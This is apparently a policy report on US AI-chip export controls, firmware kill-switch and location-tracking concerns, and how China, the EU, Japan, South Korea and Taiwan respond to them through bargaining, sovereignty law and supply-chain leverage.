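Nobody has shown a backdoor in the H20, most likely because it doesn't have one. Nvidia's closed firmware limited what outsiders could find, but Chinese companies had been buying H20s since 2024, and Chinese laboratories could take the chips apart. They had a strong reason to publish evidence of a hidden shutdown circuit, which would have vindicated the regulator and damaged Nvidia in every market. However, they might have missed a well-hidden function, or kept a discovery secret to protect their methods.

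### From the H20 to the H200

H20 sales never recovered. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from chip sales to China in exchange for export licences, according to Newsday (2026). Yet Nvidia reported only about $50 million of H20 sales for the quarter that ended that October, a negligible amount for the company.

In December Trump offered China the much more powerful H200. The January 2026 rules required a third-party review of the chips before export, barred military use, and limited Chinese buyers to half the number American customers bought. According to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), the chips also had to pass through the United States so that the government could collect its 25%. Because the H200 travelled from a Taiwanese factory to China through American territory, a regulator who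 feared tampering had more reason to suspect it than the H20.

Washington approved ten Chinese buyers for Nvidia's H200, but few chips arrived. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce official, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). By August Beijing was issuing import licences case by case, and ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 chips, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Washington allowed each company up to 100,000, most of which had to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

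The chips then began to accumulate at the border. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story from 6 November, gives a figure of about 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong, based on two people familiar with the matter. That number is hard to square with Nvidia's accounts. The company reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter to 25 October. If those sales had included the whole stockpile, the price would have been

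$2.4 billion ÷ 600,000 = $4,000 per chip,

far below what an H200 costs. Either Nvidia had not yet booked most of the stockpile as sales, or the sources' count was too high. The direction is not in doubt, because Kessler, Nvidia and the anonymous sources all describe a trade much smaller than Washington had permitted.

On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China. She did not give a reason or say whether the halt was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Washington had announced its rule on remote access a day earlier and Beijing was still withholding large-scale approval, so the halt cannot safely be attributed to the backdoor complaint.

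### Security, bargaining or protection

Some of Beijing's behaviour is consistent with a real security concern. The state security ministry gave its warning before the summons, and officials were strictest about government work, where a hidden function would do the most harm. Members of Congress were openly proposing to track exported chips, so any competent security service would have advised caution.

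The later import policy fits this explanation less well. ByteDance and Tencent received H200s, which accept firmware signed by the same party as the H20's. Beijing also made companies keep most of their allowance abroad, where Washington can reach the chips and their operators more easily. This keeps the chips off China's domestic networks, but it would make little sense as a precaution against remote shutdown.

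Bargaining might explain the timing. Chen (2025), in *For Nvidia*, points out that the summons came days after trade talks in Stockholm and two weeks after Washington reopened H20 sales. Beijing also had reason to show that it didn't regard those sales as a favour. Two members of Trump's cabinet, Scott Bessent and Howard Lutnick, had publicly called the H20 a fourth-rank product and argued that selling it would hold back Huawei. China's commerce ministry then denied ever asking for the chip.

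But the evidence that China was bargaining is almost entirely the timing of its complaint. A government normally gives up a bargaining counter when it gets a better offer. Trump offered a far better chip within five months, and Beijing was still blocking large imports almost a year after that offer. Beijing may have been holding out for Blackwell chips, though nothing in the reporting suggests it.

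The best-supported explanation is that Beijing wants to protect Chinese chipmakers. The November Reuters story attributes the stockpile to Beijing's reluctance to rely more on American technology. It also relays a July report by *The Information*, a technology news outlet, that officials would let companies buy limited numbers of H200s for training but wanted them to favour Chinese processors for inference (running finished models). Total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000 chips. A government would divide the market roughly this way if it wanted to guarantee sales for domestic chips where they are good enough and import only where they are not. Jacob Feldgoise of CSET also told Technopolis News that Beijing would rather build demand for its own industry. When Huang returned as chief executive in November 2026 after a brief resignation, the state-backed *Global Times* warned readers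 not to expect easier chip rules and urged self-reliance, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia's Huang returns to cheers in China, but political hurdles mount* (2026).

Self-reliance is partly a security policy too. Washington stopped H20 sales in April 2025 by changing its licensing rules, which required no switch in the chip. A government that saw its supply could be cut off this way would want its own suppliers even if it fully believed Nvidia's denial. Most plausibly, Beijing was worried about depending on American chips in general, and the CAC chose the backdoor allegation because it was easy to explain and American politicians had already provided material for it. If so, an audit of the H20 would not have changed the outcome much.

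### What carries over to allies

The technical worry largely applies to allies too. An H200 in Osaka accepts firmware from the same signer as one in Shenzhen, and a Japanese ministry seeking proof that the chip had no hidden function would face the same closed code. That worry can be reasonable even if the CAC's allegation, which rests on weak evidence, is false.

China's motives differ from those of US allies. Washington designed its chip controls to hold China back, and Beijing has been trying to replace American suppliers for years. Most allies want more American accelerators and have no domestic industry on Huawei's scale to protect. An allied government that raised the same complaint would more likely want a specific assurance, such as local storage of telemetry or a veto over firmware, and might buy more chips once it had one.

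Allies also have less room than China to refuse Nvidia's chips, because a government without a domestic substitute would be asking its companies to do without. China can ration H200s because chips from Huawei and others can do some of the work, but rationing is still expensive. According to the November Reuters story, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan on the mainland, about three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia card that export rules allow. Chinese companies evidently still want Nvidia's products, so the refusal comes from their government.

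Washington has a separate problem in countries that are neither allies nor rivals, because Beijing can cite any control feature to promote its own chips. The CAC made its accusation without laboratory evidence, relying only on a bill in Congress and the published views of American experts. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the fear that mandatory tracking will push foreign buyers towards Huawei, but adds that Huawei remains far behind in quality and scale. Beijing can now make a stronger case than it could in 2025, because Nvidia requires neoclouds outside the United States to run its monitoring software.

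There is little evidence so far that American chipmakers have lost sales over fears of a backdoor. China's own purchases are weak evidence, because its drive for self-reliance would probably have reduced them anyway. Technopolis News predicts that some data centres outside China will turn to rival chipmakers because American rules would make them give up Chinese customers, not because they fear a backdoor.

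The risk of lost sales would still be worth reducing, and the law's wording affects it. A buyer in Jakarta who hears that American chips contain a kill switch can't easily test the claim. If the Chip Security Act banned disabling mechanisms outright, CGTN's version of it would be easier to rebut than it is under the June 2026 wording.

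## Europe: digital sovereignty applied to AI chips

European governments want more American AI chips, while Beijing keeps them out. In a joint statement with Washington in August 2025, the European Union said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of these chips, or about a million at roughly $40,000 each. It also planned to adopt security requirements in line with American ones to keep the technology from leaking to "destinations of concern".

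In June 2026, the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed measures to make Europe less dependent on foreign technology companies. These measures and US chip controls affect the same data centres. A cloud company in Frankfurt could soon have to prove to the US government where its chips are, and to a European auditor that no foreign government can see into its service or stop it.

### From stored data to clouds and chips

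Digital sovereignty is a state's ability to run and regulate its digital systems without another state's permission. European institutions use the term more loosely. The Commission's research centre, quoted in European Parliament Research's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), describes a capacity for "strategic independence" while staying open to global networks. Electron Libre's *72 mentions of "sovereignty," zero definitions* counts the uses of the word and its adjective in the Commission's cloud proposal. The vagueness makes coalitions easier to form, because a government that fears surveillance can support the same bill as one that mainly wants to help its own industry.

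The European debate began with stored data. After Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance in 2013, the EU's highest court twice struck down arrangements for sending Europeans' personal data to the United States. In the second ruling, in 2020, one of the court's main objections was to Section 702, the American law on foreign intelligence collection. An obvious response was to store the data in Europe, but American law can still reach a server in Dublin if it belongs to an American company.

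Attention therefore turned to who controls the cloud company. France wanted the top grade of a planned EU cloud certificate to exclude providers subject to foreign law. The Netherlands, Ireland and several other countries resisted, and the EU had not adopted the certificate by June 2026. When the International Criminal Court's prosecutor lost his Microsoft email in 2025, politicians began to worry about interrupted services as well as surveillance.

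Chips came into the debate because of shortages. The Commission proposed the first Chips Act in February 2022, after the pandemic disrupted deliveries to European factories. In late 2025 a dispute over Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands, interrupted supplies again, and some European companies had to suspend production, according to Agence Europe's *Semiconductors, EU wants to secure its place in global market*. European law has been slower to deal with a different danger, the remote control of chips already in a data centre.

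### Four levels of cloud sovereignty

The European Commission's proposed *Cloud and AI Development Act* (CADA, 2026) starts from Europe's weak position in cloud computing. EU providers' share of their home market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has not recovered. Three non-EU companies control over 70% of that market. The Commission lists "remote access and control" among the resulting risks, along with sabotage, espionage, embargoes and sanctions.

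CADA would define four levels of assurance for cloud services and tell public bodies which levels they may buy. Ordinary offices would need at least level 1. Bodies whose work helps preserve public order, such as police forces, courts and defence ministries, would need level 2, 3 or 4, depending on a risk assessment by their government. The criteria are in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026):

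| Level | Who checks | Can a US-controlled provider qualify? | Rule on foreign software |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The provider assesses itself | Yes, if established in the EU | No rule on remote features |
| 2 | Independent auditor | Yes, if it can prevent foreign access and disruption | Block disruptive remote features and audit security-relevant code |
| 3 | Independent auditor | Only if the Commission has recognised the United States | Same as level 2 |
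| 4 | Independent auditor | No | No foreign company may have effective control of the software |

Level 2 would already be difficult for an American company. It would have to show that it had measures to prevent a foreign state from reading customers' data or disrupting the service, and that its parent could not make it apply foreign sanctions unless European or national law allowed them. Microsoft's French legal director told a Senate inquiry in 2025 that he could not guarantee that French data would be protected from American orders. An auditor who applied the criteria literally might therefore fail every American-owned cloud, while a more lenient one might accept a European subsidiary with its own staff and encryption keys.

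Foreign companies could apply at level 3 if the Commission recognised their country. That country must not have measures to compel a provider to disrupt its service, or to impede the supply of "state-of-the-art technologies and services". The United States would struggle to meet either condition. Mondaq's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans* notes that Washington's order against Anthropic's models came nine days after the Commission published its package. Großwald's *European Commission Tables Cloud and AI Development Act, Ring-Fencing Defence Procurement* (2026) expects large cloud companies to lobby over how the levels are defined, and says the recognition clause is the one to watch.

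These rules bind public buyers, so a neocloud in Lyon with only private customers could ignore them for now. But the Commission could later require risk assessments from private companies in critical sectors such as energy and banking.

### Does firmware count as software?

The CADA annexes cover software but not hardware. Both terms come from the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which defines software as the part of a system that consists of computer code. Firmware is code, so an accelerator's firmware should count as software and be covered, even though the accelerator itself is not.

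On that reading, a cloud at level 2 or 3 would have to "block any remote features that could materially tamper with or disrupt a device", including during updates. It would also need a source-code audit of security-relevant components and a plan for replacing the software if its supplier failed or a foreign state restricted it. These are sensible responses to the danger that Nvidia's firmware signing key presents. But most of the relevant firmware is closed, and a cloud company in Warsaw cannot make Nvidia show it to an auditor.

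Level 4 creates a harder problem because it bars foreign companies from having effective control over the design, maintenance or evolution of the software, and Nvidia has that control over its firmware. A level 4 service could therefore own Nvidia's chips but not run the firmware they need to start. Regulators could avoid this by treating firmware as part of the hardware, but then the rules would not cover the code where a kill switch would be easiest to hide.

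The blocking clause also covers some kinds of control more clearly than others. A stop command is plainly a remote feature, but an expiring licence may not be, since the chip halts by itself when no new licence arrives. The broader rule against foreign disruption of the service would probably cover such a licence, but it applies to American-controlled clouds, not to a German-owned cloud that uses American chips. Legislators could close the gap by also banning hardware or firmware that needs a foreign party's renewed permission to run.

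Many public buyers of AI computing might end up outside the rules in practice. CADA lets them buy an unrecognised service if no reasonable alternative exists or if compliance would be disproportionately expensive. If no cloud with modern accelerators could pass an audit, these buyers would normally rely on this exception.

### Chips Act 2.0 and the timetable

The companion proposal, the European Commission's *Chips Act 2.0* (2026), is mainly about making chips and securing their supply. It would allow public buyers to consider security of supply alongside price when buying equipment containing chips for essential services or critical infrastructure. A foreign chipmaker could lose points if its government might block deliveries. CADA would add a preference for European technology, including hardware, but suggests limiting it to 15 of 120 points (12.5%) and says it must not decide a contract.

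Remote control of chips might come up in a separate risk assessment that the Commission plans to run alongside Chips Act 2.0. The assessment would cover technical vulnerabilities and "non-technical factors" in semiconductors that public bodies buy for certain critical sectors. A supplier's duty to obey a foreign government could reasonably count as a non-technical factor. The assessment could give the EU evidence for a later rule, though it wouldn't ban anything itself. The Commission could also bring hardware into CADA's scope by using its power to amend the annexes, which it must review at least every 18 months. Opponents could object that such amendments can change only non-essential parts of an EU law.

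Neither proposal is law yet. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, must both approve the chips proposal, according to the European Parliament's *Chips Act 2.0* (2026), and CADA needs the same two approvals. Parliament presented a report on CADA on 11 November, according to Euronews' *La UE quiere más soberanía en la nube y la IA* (2026). A week later, Parliament's research service still listed it as legislation in progress.

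Even after CADA's adoption, governments would have a year to assess their risks and then up to 12 months to move to a different cloud. If it came into force in January 2028, some agencies might not finish moving until early 2030. The Chip Security Act, which Congress could pass this winter, would impose its basic requirement within a year.

### Would compulsory reporting break EU law?

Nvidia already requires European neoclouds to send reports through its Fleet Intelligence software. Le Monde Informatique's *Nvidia impose la traçabilité de ses GPU IA aux néoclouds étrangers* (2026) adds that Nvidia will continue to inspect customers' sites after delivery. Whether European law limits these reports depends on what they contain and who demands them.

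The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is a weak basis for resisting chip controls, because it protects information about identifiable people, and a chip's serial number or temperature normally identifies nobody. An IP address can identify someone, as can a usage record if only one researcher works on the machine. Even then, a European company may send personal data to American firms that have joined the EU–US Data Privacy Framework, which the EU's General Court upheld in September 2025. Article 48 limits the enforcement of foreign orders for personal data, but a location check can omit such data.

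The Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, is more relevant because it covers non-personal data. Article 32 requires cloud providers to take measures against foreign governments' access to data in the EU where that access would conflict with European or national law. If a foreign authority orders a provider to hand over such data, and no international agreement covers the order, the provider may comply in a case of conflict only if:

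- the foreign legal system requires the order to be specific, reasoned and proportionate
- a court there can review the provider's objection
- that court can take into account the interests that European law protects.

Suppose that BIS ordered the Frankfurt cloud company to report the location and user of every accelerator each month. Such a blanket order is hardly specific, and it is doubtful that it would meet the second condition, because export-control decisions receive little judicial review. But the company would first have to show that complying would conflict with European or national law. That would be easy if the reports revealed a defence ministry's secret project, but much harder if they covered only chips that anyone can rent. It is also unclear whether Article 32 protects data about the provider's own machines, since its main purpose is to protect customers' data.

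Nvidia's requirement largely avoids Article 32 because a company, not a government, imposes it. The Frankfurt company would agree by contract to send telemetry to Nvidia. If Nvidia stored the data in the United States, BIS could ask Nvidia for it there, and Article 32 covers only data held in the EU. A European operator may have a better argument under Article 13, under which a business is not bound by unfair data terms that another business imposed on it unilaterally. The law presumes a term unfair if it lets the stronger party use the weaker party's sensitive commercial data in a way that seriously harms the weaker party. A term requiring proof of location for a lawful export audit would probably survive that test. A term requiring minute-by-minute utilisation readings would be easier to challenge, because those readings can reveal when a customer is training a model.

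CADA would create a more direct conflict. At levels 1 to 3, customer data must stay in the EU unless the public body explicitly decides otherwise, and the annexes count telemetry as customer data. At level 2 and above, a further clause bars data generated by using the service from leaving the EU "in any case". A neocloud that ran a ministry's AI models would lose its certificate if it streamed utilisation data to a server in California. Storing the data in Frankfurt would satisfy the location rule, but Nvidia would still control it, so an auditor would have reason to ask whether Washington could demand a copy.

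The simplest solution would be to send less data. European landmark servers would report only failed checks, and operators would keep utilisation readings to themselves. European law would help negotiators argue for this, but it would not protect a company that refused to report. Washington could withhold the company's next shipment of chips, which might cost it more than a European fine.

### Europe's dependence in figures

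Europe's public supercomputers give a rough idea of Nvidia's share of its AI computing. At the end of 2025, these were the four largest in the EU's joint supercomputing programme:

| Machine | Country | Accelerators | Supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| JUPITER | Germany | about 23,500 | Nvidia |
| Leonardo | Italy | about 13,800 | Nvidia |
| LUMI | Finland | about 11,900 | AMD |
| MareNostrum 5 | Spain | about 4,500 | Nvidia |

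By number of chips, Nvidia's share is

(23,500 + 13,800 + 4,500) ÷ 53,700 ≈ 78%.

The figure leaves out commercial data centres and counts older and newer chips equally, so it is only an indication. The American share is 100%, since AMD is also a Californian company.

Planned data centres would increase this dependence. In April 2025 the Commission announced that it wanted up to five "AI gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. Five would need about 500,000 chips, more than nine times as many as the four supercomputers contain. Private companies are also buying American chips. Mistral, the French company that European politicians most often present as an alternative to American AI developers, announced in 2025 that it would build a data centre near Paris with 18,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips.

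European substitutes are a long way off. The French company SiPearl designs central processors for supercomputers, which do not replace accelerators. VSORA, also French, and Axelera, from the Netherlands, design chips mainly for running finished models. All three rely on Asian factories. The Commission says the EU is almost entirely dependent on the United States and Asia for the most advanced chips. Its planned factory for AI chips might begin pilot production between 2030 and 2033, so the gigafactories will probably have to open with imported accelerators.

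The French president, Emmanuel Macron, told Politico in an interview that Europe was "very, very dependent" on Nvidia and that anyone building data centres today needed its products. trend.at's *Macron warnt Europäer vor Abhängigkeit von Nvidia* (2026) reported the remarks on 1 December, a day after Nvidia announced its monitoring requirement. Macron added that other companies offered comparable products and that Europe was beginning to diversify, which he said was also his own strategy.

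Buying from more than one supplier could lower prices and protect buyers from a shortage of Nvidia chips. It would do less for sovereignty if the second supplier were AMD, because Washington could send both companies the same export-control letter. To reduce Washington's power over its computing, Europe would need accelerators whose firmware keys belonged to a company outside American jurisdiction. Macron's remarks, as reported by trend.at, are evidence of French concern about a dominant supplier. They are only indirect evidence of concern about chip controls, because he did not mention firmware, location checks or Fleet Intelligence in them.

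### ASML as leverage

Europe does have one company that American chip designers cannot do without. The Dutch firm ASML is the only manufacturer of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. TSMC uses them to make Nvidia's accelerators in Taiwan. The machines need regular servicing, so ASML's influence continues after the sale.

ASML may have the kind of switch that Europeans fear in American chips. Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that ASML could remotely disable its most advanced machines in Taiwan if China invaded, and that the company had reassured Dutch officials that it could do so. The case shows that a supplier can build remote disablement into essential equipment and still find buyers, although these buyers had no other supplier.

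Europe would find it difficult to use ASML against Washington. If the Netherlands stopped ASML from exporting or servicing its machines, production of Nvidia's chips would suffer, and European customers would face delays too. The machines contain American technology, including light sources that an ASML subsidiary makes in San Diego, so Washington could retaliate by cutting off parts. The Dutch government, which issues the export licences, would also have the main say, and other member states could not count on it to risk the country's most valuable company over a dispute about telemetry.

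So far Washington has had more success in using ASML for its own purposes. Under American pressure, the Dutch government has never allowed the company to ship an extreme ultraviolet machine to China, and since 2023 it has also required licences for some older models. The MATCH Act, now before Congress with the Chip Security Act, would push the Dutch to tighten these controls.

That bill gives Europe a more realistic way to use its position. American restrictions on ASML's sales and servicing work best if the Dutch government enforces them willingly. It could offer its cooperation in exchange for limits on chip controls, such as European landmark servers and a written ban on remote disablement. This bargain would not threaten anyone's chip supply, but ASML would have to give up Chinese revenue for the benefit of European cloud companies.

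### European objections to American chip controls

The Commission has already objected publicly to American controls on AI chips, although its complaint was about access to the chips. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which placed ten EU countries in a favoured group and limited how many advanced chips the other 17, including Poland and Portugal, could import. The basic limit for most countries outside the group was about 50,000 H100s over three years. Commissioners Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič replied that the EU was "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk". The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May, before its main requirements took effect.

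This episode matters for location checks because it showed that Washington was willing to treat EU members differently. The Chip Security Act's June 2026 text would again allow rules that vary by region and by company. Lighter rules for Germany than for Bulgaria would be awkward in a single market, where a company can move servers between the two countries without a customs check.

Christophe Grudler, a member of the European Parliament, is the clearest European advocate of the sovereignty objection. After the withdrawal of Anthropic's models, he said that the United States held a real kill switch, referring to American technology in general, not chips specifically. European governments would probably make the same complaint about a licence check in an accelerator, because a cloud cannot keep running if its chips stop. This is an inference from statements like Grudler's and from CADA's rules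 on remote features.

There is less reason to think they would oppose simple location checks. CADA's criteria protect customers' data and continuity of service. A check that reports only whether a chip is in Europe threatens neither, and the EU has promised Washington in writing to help prevent leakage.

### The case for working with Washington

Some of the resistance to Europe's sovereignty measures comes from companies with an obvious commercial interest. European Parliament Research reports that critics of CADA, mostly from outside the EU, call it discriminatory and worry about losing access to the market. The critics have a point, because the motives behind the act are mixed. Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that members of the Parliament want it both to increase European control and to help European companies compete globally.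 A rule that keeps American clouds out of a defence ministry may be good security policy, but it also guarantees sales for their European rivals.

Cost is a concern inside the Commission too. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board (2026), which reviews the Commission's assessments of its own proposals, asked for CADA's summary of costs and benefits to include the costs of migrating to new clouds, because they affected the total. Specialised AI software would make such moves more expensive, since engineers have spent years adapting programs to CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and a ministry that switched accelerators would have to rewrite or retest much of its code.

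The Commission says that separate national rules on sovereign clouds would divide the EU's internal market, and it offers CADA as the remedy. But a European standard that conflicted with American chip rules would divide a larger market. Nvidia might have to maintain a separate version of its monitoring software for Europe, which could make small European neoclouds wait longer for new products. Agence Europe quotes a European source who accepted that the EU must live with some "interdependence" in semiconductors.

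Europeans also have their own reasons to stop chips from being diverted. Western components have repeatedly turned up in Russian missiles and drones in Ukraine, often after passing through third countries. Since March 2024, the EU has required its exporters to include a clause in many contracts that forbids resale to Russia. A government that supports this rule already accepts that a seller's responsibility can continue after delivery, so it would have trouble arguing that Washington may not ask where an accelerator went, especially since a contract clause is easier to evade than a timing check on a chip's location.

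In the August 2025 joint statement, Washington said it would try to make chip exports easier once Europe had suitable security requirements. This gives the EU an opening to propose its own version of the checks, in which it would run the landmark servers and investigate missing chips itself. That would serve the shared aim of keeping chips from China, but the EU would first have to decide which of its agencies, or its 27 governments, should do the work.

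## Japan, South Korea and Taiwan: suppliers that depend on US protection

Europe's influence over the chip supply comes mainly from ASML, while companies in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan do most of the other work of making an accelerator. TSMC makes Nvidia's processors in Taiwan using Japanese chemicals and machines, then packages them with memory that comes mostly from South Korea. Buyers in these countries purchase some of the finished chips, which accept only firmware that Nvidia has signed.

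All three governments also rely on the United States for defence. Treaties commit Washington to help defend Japan, where it keeps more than 50,000 troops, and South Korea, where it keeps about 28,500. Taiwan has no such treaty. Under the Taiwan Relations Act of 1979, Washington supplies the island with defensive weapons but doesn't promise to fight for it.

None of the three governments is known to have objected publicly to the Chip Security Act, to kill-switch proposals or to the monitoring requirement that Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026. This is weak evidence that they approve. Nvidia's announcement is less than a week old, and governments that need American protection tend to complain in private. Any account of their views therefore has to rely largely on their interests, which include a good deal of computing on American chips:

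| Country | Programme | Accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | ABCI 3.0, a public research machine | 6,128 Nvidia H200s |
| Japan | SoftBank's AI computing platform, mid-2025 | More than 10,000, from Nvidia |
| South Korea | Government purchase for universities, start-ups and national projects, 2025 | About 13,000, mostly Nvidia B200s |
| South Korea | Supply plan that Nvidia announced in October 2025 | More than 260,000, about 50,000 of them for the government |
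| Taiwan | Nano 4, a public supercomputer | 1,760 Nvidia H200s and 144 Blackwell chips |
| Taiwan | "AI factory" that Foxconn, Nvidia and the government announced in May 2025 | 10,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips |

### What a supplier could refuse to do

Nvidia needs these suppliers to make an accelerator, but it can add most control features without their help. Timing checks work on chips that customers have already installed. Fleet Intelligence is software, and Nvidia could add a licence check of the kind Petrie proposed in 2024 through a firmware update. SK Hynix, the largest maker of memory for accelerators, could stop supplying Nvidia, but if it continues, it can't prevent Nvidia from adding a licence check to the firmware.

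A feature in the circuitry, such as Petrie's security blocks, would have to be made in TSMC's factories. TSMC might not recognise the blocks among tens of billions of transistors. If it recognised them and refused to make the chip, it would lose one of its largest customers. Nvidia could adapt the design for Samsung's or Intel's factories, which would probably take more than a year. A refusal could therefore delay a hardware feature but probably not prevent it.

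House drafters have tried to keep manufacturers out of the dispute. The U.S. House of Representatives' July 2025 draft of the *Chip Security Act* (2025) would exempt companies from its requirements for chips they fabricate but did not design. This would cover TSMC, and Samsung when it manufactures for someone else. The June 2026 text would still let Commerce require anyone involved in making the chips to provide information for its chip register, so Washington could ask TSMC for records even if Nvidia had to do the checking.

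TSMC's knowledge of the chips it makes may be more useful to allies than its power to withhold them. It makes Nvidia's chips from Nvidia's design files, so its engineers could help check that a finished chip matched the published design and contained no undeclared circuit. Nvidia would have to agree, because its designs are confidential. The Taiwanese or Japanese government could ask for such an inspection of its own accelerators without threatening anyone's supply.

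### Japan

Japanese companies make roughly nine-tenths of the world's photoresist, the light-sensitive chemical that chipmakers use to print patterns. Tokyo Electron makes a similar share of the machines that apply it. Advantest makes machines that test Nvidia's processors, and the food company Ajinomoto makes nearly all of the insulating film in the bases that advanced processors sit on.

In July 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, Japan tightened licensing for exports of three chipmaking chemicals to South Korea, citing security concerns. Samsung and SK Hynix kept their factories running, the South Korean government funded the development of substitutes, and Japan lifted the measures in March 2023. Japan would find it even harder to use chip materials to influence Nvidia's firmware, because TSMC's factories in Taiwan would run short before any American company was affected.

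Japan is also becoming more dependent on American chips. Fugaku, its best-known supercomputer, uses processors that Fujitsu designed and has no accelerators. Its successor, planned for about 2030, will combine Fujitsu processors with Nvidia GPUs. The Japanese company Preferred Networks designs accelerators called MN-Core, but they have far less software and far fewer customers than Nvidia's. The government has put more than 1.7 trillion yen into Rapidus, a new manufacturer that aims to mass-produce advanced chips in 2027. Rapidus could eventually make Japanese accelerators with Japanese signing keys, but its manufacturing process comes from IBM, so American export law could still apply to its factory.

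For Japan, the MATCH Act is a more pressing dispute with Washington than location checks on chips. China accounted for about two-fifths of Tokyo Electron's sales in the year to March 2025, and the bill would restrict some of those sales and the servicing that follows them. A government with limited influence in Congress would probably use it to oppose a bill that threatens billions of dollars in revenue before complaining about chip tracking.

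Beijing can also punish Japan for cooperating. *New Momentum, Old Problems*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes supply chain regulations from April 2026 that combine China's export controls and anti-sanctions powers. The think tank expects China to use them faster if Congress targets foreign suppliers of Chinese chipmakers. The paper is about transatlantic policy, but Japan is at least as exposed. In January 2026 China banned exports to Japan of goods with both civilian and military uses if they would serve Japan's military, after Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi said that an attack on Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival.

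These pressures give Tokyo reasons to avoid taking a public position for or against American tracking. A public attack on it would annoy the United States, which protects Japan, and give China material for propaganda. An enthusiastic endorsement, or a prominent landmark server in Japan for catching smugglers, could lead Beijing to retaliate. If Tokyo wants changes, it will probably ask for modest ones, such as storing telemetry in Japan and keeping government sites out of the register.

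### South Korea

SK Hynix and Samsung made about four-fifths of the world's high-bandwidth memory in mid-2025. Manufacturers stack these memory chips on top of one another and place them beside the processor, so that data arrives fast enough to keep it busy. A B200 has eight stacks. If all the accelerators in Nvidia's plan for South Korea were B200s, they would contain

260,000 × 8 ≈ 2.1 million stacks.

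Korean companies would have made many of those memory stacks, sold them to Nvidia, and bought them back inside a finished product. The American company Micron makes most of the remaining high-bandwidth memory and could not replace the Korean supply quickly, so Seoul has a strong position in negotiations over prices or deliveries.

South Korea is also closer than Japan or Europe to having accelerators outside Nvidia's control. FuriosaAI and Rebellions both sell chips for running trained models. A Korean company can hold the signing keys for such chips, so Washington might obstruct their manufacture but couldn't affect installed ones by giving Nvidia an order. Customers have been slow to switch. The government first wanted half the chips in its planned National AI Computing Centre to be Korean by 2030. Two tenders attracted no bids, partly because of other unattractive terms, and the government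 dropped the requirement. A consortium led by Samsung SDS, Samsung's computing services company, is now due to install 15,000 accelerators there by 2028.

Korean chipmakers already depend on renewals from Washington. Samsung makes much of its flash memory in the Chinese city of Xi'an, and SK Hynix makes much of its ordinary memory in Wuxi. Both factories need American equipment. Until the end of 2025, a standing authorisation let the companies bring it in. Washington then replaced that with an approval covering only 2026. Production continued, but a one-year approval makes it hard to plan a three-year factory upgrade. A Korean data centre using accelerators with expiring licences would be in a similar position, except that its chips would stop working if Washington did not renew the licences.

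Korean newspapers have followed the tracking proposals since May 2025, when Asia Business Daily's *US Congress Pushes for Nvidia AI Chip Location Tracking* reported Representative Foster's plans. The matter became more immediate when Nvidia made location tracking mandatory for GPUs overseas. On 3 December 2026, the Korean news site Newspim published *엔비디아, 해외 GPU 위치 추적 의무화…네이버·삼성SDS도 영향권?* (심, 2026), which described the requirement as extending American export controls from the sale of chips to their operation. In the headline, 심 asked whether it would affect Samsung SDS and Naver, South Korea's largest internet portal.

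The answer depends on what Nvidia means by a neocloud. Another Korean report, *엔비디아, 中 AI칩 우회로 차단…"위치 확인 의무화"* (박, 2026), defines neoclouds as operators that install AI chips in data centres and provide AI computing to businesses. Naver's cloud company would fit that definition, although the word usually refers to specialists. If Nvidia also counted Samsung SDS, Nvidia's monitoring software could end up in the government's flagship computing centre.

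Bae Sung-jun, a Naver Cloud executive, has come close to stating the sovereignty objection. At a forum in Seoul on 6 October, he said that sovereignty over computing meant having the right to make decisions, not owning everything (최, 2026, *"컴퓨팅 주권은 소유 아닌 의사결정권"⋯네이버클라우드, 'AI 운영 주권' 개념 제시*). Bae accepted that South Korea would have to use foreign chips, but he wanted Koreans to keep the power to decide where data is stored, which security rules apply, and how a service runs or changes.

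Bae was talking about cloud computing in general, not location checks or kill switches. Applied to chips, his definition would allow a simple location check, because Koreans would still make those decisions, but not a licence that a foreign government could refuse to renew. He also had a commercial interest, since he mainly recommended that the government buy more cloud services from Korean companies, and his own is one of the largest.

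Seoul's recent policy has been more relaxed than Bae's. South Korea's intelligence agency, which sets security rules for public clouds, is preparing to let providers keep the control plane abroad, according to 한 (2026), in *공공 클라우드 외산 문턱 낮아지나…국내업계 "역차별 없어야"*. The control plane is the software that creates, configures and shuts down customers' machines. Korean cloud companies say they don't oppose foreign competition itself, but they have already invested to meet the stricter rules. The European Commission's proposed cloud law moves in the opposite direction. If South Korea lets foreign companies control public clouds from abroad, it seems unlikely to reject a chip because the chip responds to a timing signal.

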